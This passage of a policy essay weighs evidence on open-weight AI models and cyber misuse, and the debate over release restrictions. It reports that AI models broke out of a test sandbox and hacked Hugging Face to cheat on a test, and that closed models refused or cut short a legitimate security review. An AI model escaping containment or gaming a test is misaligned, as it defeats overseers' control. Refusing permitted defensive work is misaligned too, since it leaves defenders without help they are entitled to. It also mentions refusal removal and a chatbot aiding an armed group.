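| 5% | 77% | 44% |

At the higher rate, silence almost rules out the five attacks. At the lower rate, it moves us only from 50% to 44%.

Saxe gives a reason to expect a low rate for self-hosted models. Attackers who use a closed model leave logs, which could later reveal their methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk had discouraged attackers from using AI agents, and that GLM-5.2 removed that risk because attackers can run the model privately on eight data-centre processors.

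This difference in logging could also explain why public reports mostly involve closed models. Suppose attackers carried out 20 attacks with closed models and 20 with self-hosted open-weight models. If investigators detected and attributed 80% of the first group and 5% of the second, the public would hear about 16 attacks with closed models and one with an open-weight model. The actual rates are unknown, so we can't tell from the public record which kind attackers prefer.

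Some attackers fall between these extremes. In the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) discusses services that sell access to models whose refusals someone has removed. Such a service could keep logs, but investigators would need to know about it and get its cooperation.

The detection rate we should assume also depends on the claim. If an attack cut off power to a large city, everyone would notice, even if nobody found out which model the attackers had used. The absence of such an event is strong evidence against the prediction of immediate disaster, which Lambert was mainly arguing against. It is much weaker evidence that GLM-5.3 hasn't helped with thefts or espionage, because victims may keep quiet or not know that an attacker used AI.

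One month may also be too short. If attackers need three months to build tools around a new model, we would see no attacks after one month even if investigators could detect every one. *Guardrails Under Test* describes arrests and prosecutions as lagging indicators, because they reflect what people did months or years earlier and include only cases that led to charges.

Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, shows how long it can take to detect AI use. Former members told Juelich in interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026 that the group had begun using AI years before. The study draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction. Ingram's *The handler was the app* gives an example from the study, in which a commander asked a chatbot how fighters on motorcycles could cross the trenches around military bases. The fighters practised and then took a base. These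 accounts depend on memory, and the fighters might have succeeded without the chatbot.

There may never be a single major event to detect. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects extremists to use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, and expects the effects to build up gradually. Use by states may be especially hard to observe. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Saxe discusses how states could further train models such as GLM and Kimi to make cyber weapons.

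There are also reasons to doubt that disaster will follow once attackers have had time to adapt. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) argues that people in US cyber policy have repeatedly and wrongly predicted catastrophe for thirty years. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) notes that for several years attackers have had AI that can help them deceive people, and it hasn't completely changed how they work. Those years are a better test than GLM-5.3's first month because attackers had more time to adapt. But the AI was less capable, so they are weak evidence about agents that build their own exploits.

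### When closed models refused to help defenders

In July 2026, Hugging Face had to investigate an accidental attack by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had turned off safeguards to test the models' hacking ability. The models broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face needed a model to examine real attack commands and exploit code. The leading closed models' safeguards interfered because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This helped the company reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says the work took hours rather than days, and none of its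 sensitive data had to leave the company.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng had a similar problem with a security review of OpenWorker, an agent program Ng helped create. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng writes that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to complete the review. One stopped early, and the service running the other tried to switch to a less capable model. Ng's team then finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng also reports hearing from several security officers who were frustrated with closed models for the same reason.

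These are anecdotes, and Ng's letter promotes an open-source product. But the cases show that strict filters can block defenders as well as attackers, since both can ask for the same technical work. Working without a provider helped Hugging Face because nobody else could interrupt the work or see the data, and it helps criminals for the same reason.

According to Axios, Z.ai credits its GLM models with finding over 2,400 security flaws, more than 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Z.ai also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Those maintainers might be able to use a closed model instead, so we can't credit open weights with the whole total. Measuring the added benefit of open weights would require comparing what defenders achieve with an open-weight model to what they could achieve with the best closed model available to them.

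Developers of closed models can reduce the problem by giving verified defenders a version with fewer restrictions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register to use their best models for finding and exploiting flaws. This works best if a company registers before an attack, because it may not be able to wait for approval during one.

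### One finding, opposite policies

Both sides of the dispute over open releases accept that someone can remove an open-weight model's refusals. Those who favour limits conclude that checks have to come before release. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post, argues that the safeguards developers rely on for closed models offer little or no defence once a model's weights are public. Fasano and colleagues likewise treat GLM-5.3's weak safeguards as a significant gain for attackers.

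On this view, the lack of reported serious incidents so far is not very reassuring. A provider can withdraw a closed model after the first serious incident, but nobody can recall an open-weight one. Before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use the model. Waiting for proof of harm is therefore riskier with an open release, though being unable to recall a model doesn't make harm any more likely.

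*Guardrails Under Test* also recommends action before release, but explicitly rejects the idea that its findings are a case against open models. It proposes that developers test how well a model resists abliteration, and that companies hosting open-weight models also have safety obligations. Those obligations wouldn't stop someone running a model on their own hardware, but they could affect the larger group of people who depend on a host.

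Opponents of limits start from the same finding. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* argues that sophisticated users already have open models that are good enough for many kinds of misuse, so we should concentrate on limiting the damage. The security experts in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) also think established security controls can manage much of the threat. These controls work whichever model the attacker uses.

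Saxe called the open-weight model GLM-5.2 a security emergency but still wants American companies to release more open-weight models. Saxe argued that restricting models mainly holds back defenders, who outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. Saxe also wants closed models to be widely available, with monitoring. The argument depends on defenders using their advantages. A hospital with an old computer system and a small IT team may not benefit much from defenders having more computing power overall.

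The dispute over open models also involves power and a lot of money. In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is that they stop power from becoming concentrated in a few companies. Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, runs the chipmaker Nvidia, while Dario Amodei, who is more cautious, runs Anthropic, which sells access to closed models.

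A national ban also wouldn't stop criminals abroad from running copies they had already downloaded. Uren argues that banning foreign open-weight models makes no sense for the United States, because American companies have good reasons to use them, as Hugging Face did. In an earlier column, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Uren interprets a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

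Leading open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so limiting their release might give defenders a little time to fix flaws, unless another developer releases an equally capable model first. Z.ai tried this on a small scale, delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Two weeks may be enough to fix only the most urgent flaws.

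### The Belfer Center's predictions

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI might make possible a first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack. The paper, from Harvard's Belfer Center, considers how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the attack.

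In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper explained that an attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds resemble those in some AI laws. A theft of billions from a cryptocurrency exchange would exceed the damage threshold, but it would count only if it was an act of terrorism and AI had helped.

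Casper expects the first major attack to involve either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards. An attack using a well-protected closed model would count against this prediction. For the test to be fair, someone has to define "poor safeguards" in advance, because any safeguard that fails to prevent a disaster will look poor afterwards.

Casper's prediction is about how the first attack will happen, so a year without one wouldn't refute it. By contrast, Lawson cites an Axios report from October 2026 that AI companies expected a major catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, within 6 to 12 months. That forecast will have failed if no such catastrophe happens by October 2027, but Casper could still be right about the first attack. Checking Casper's prediction would also require investigators to identify the model, which could be difficult if the attackers ran it themselves.
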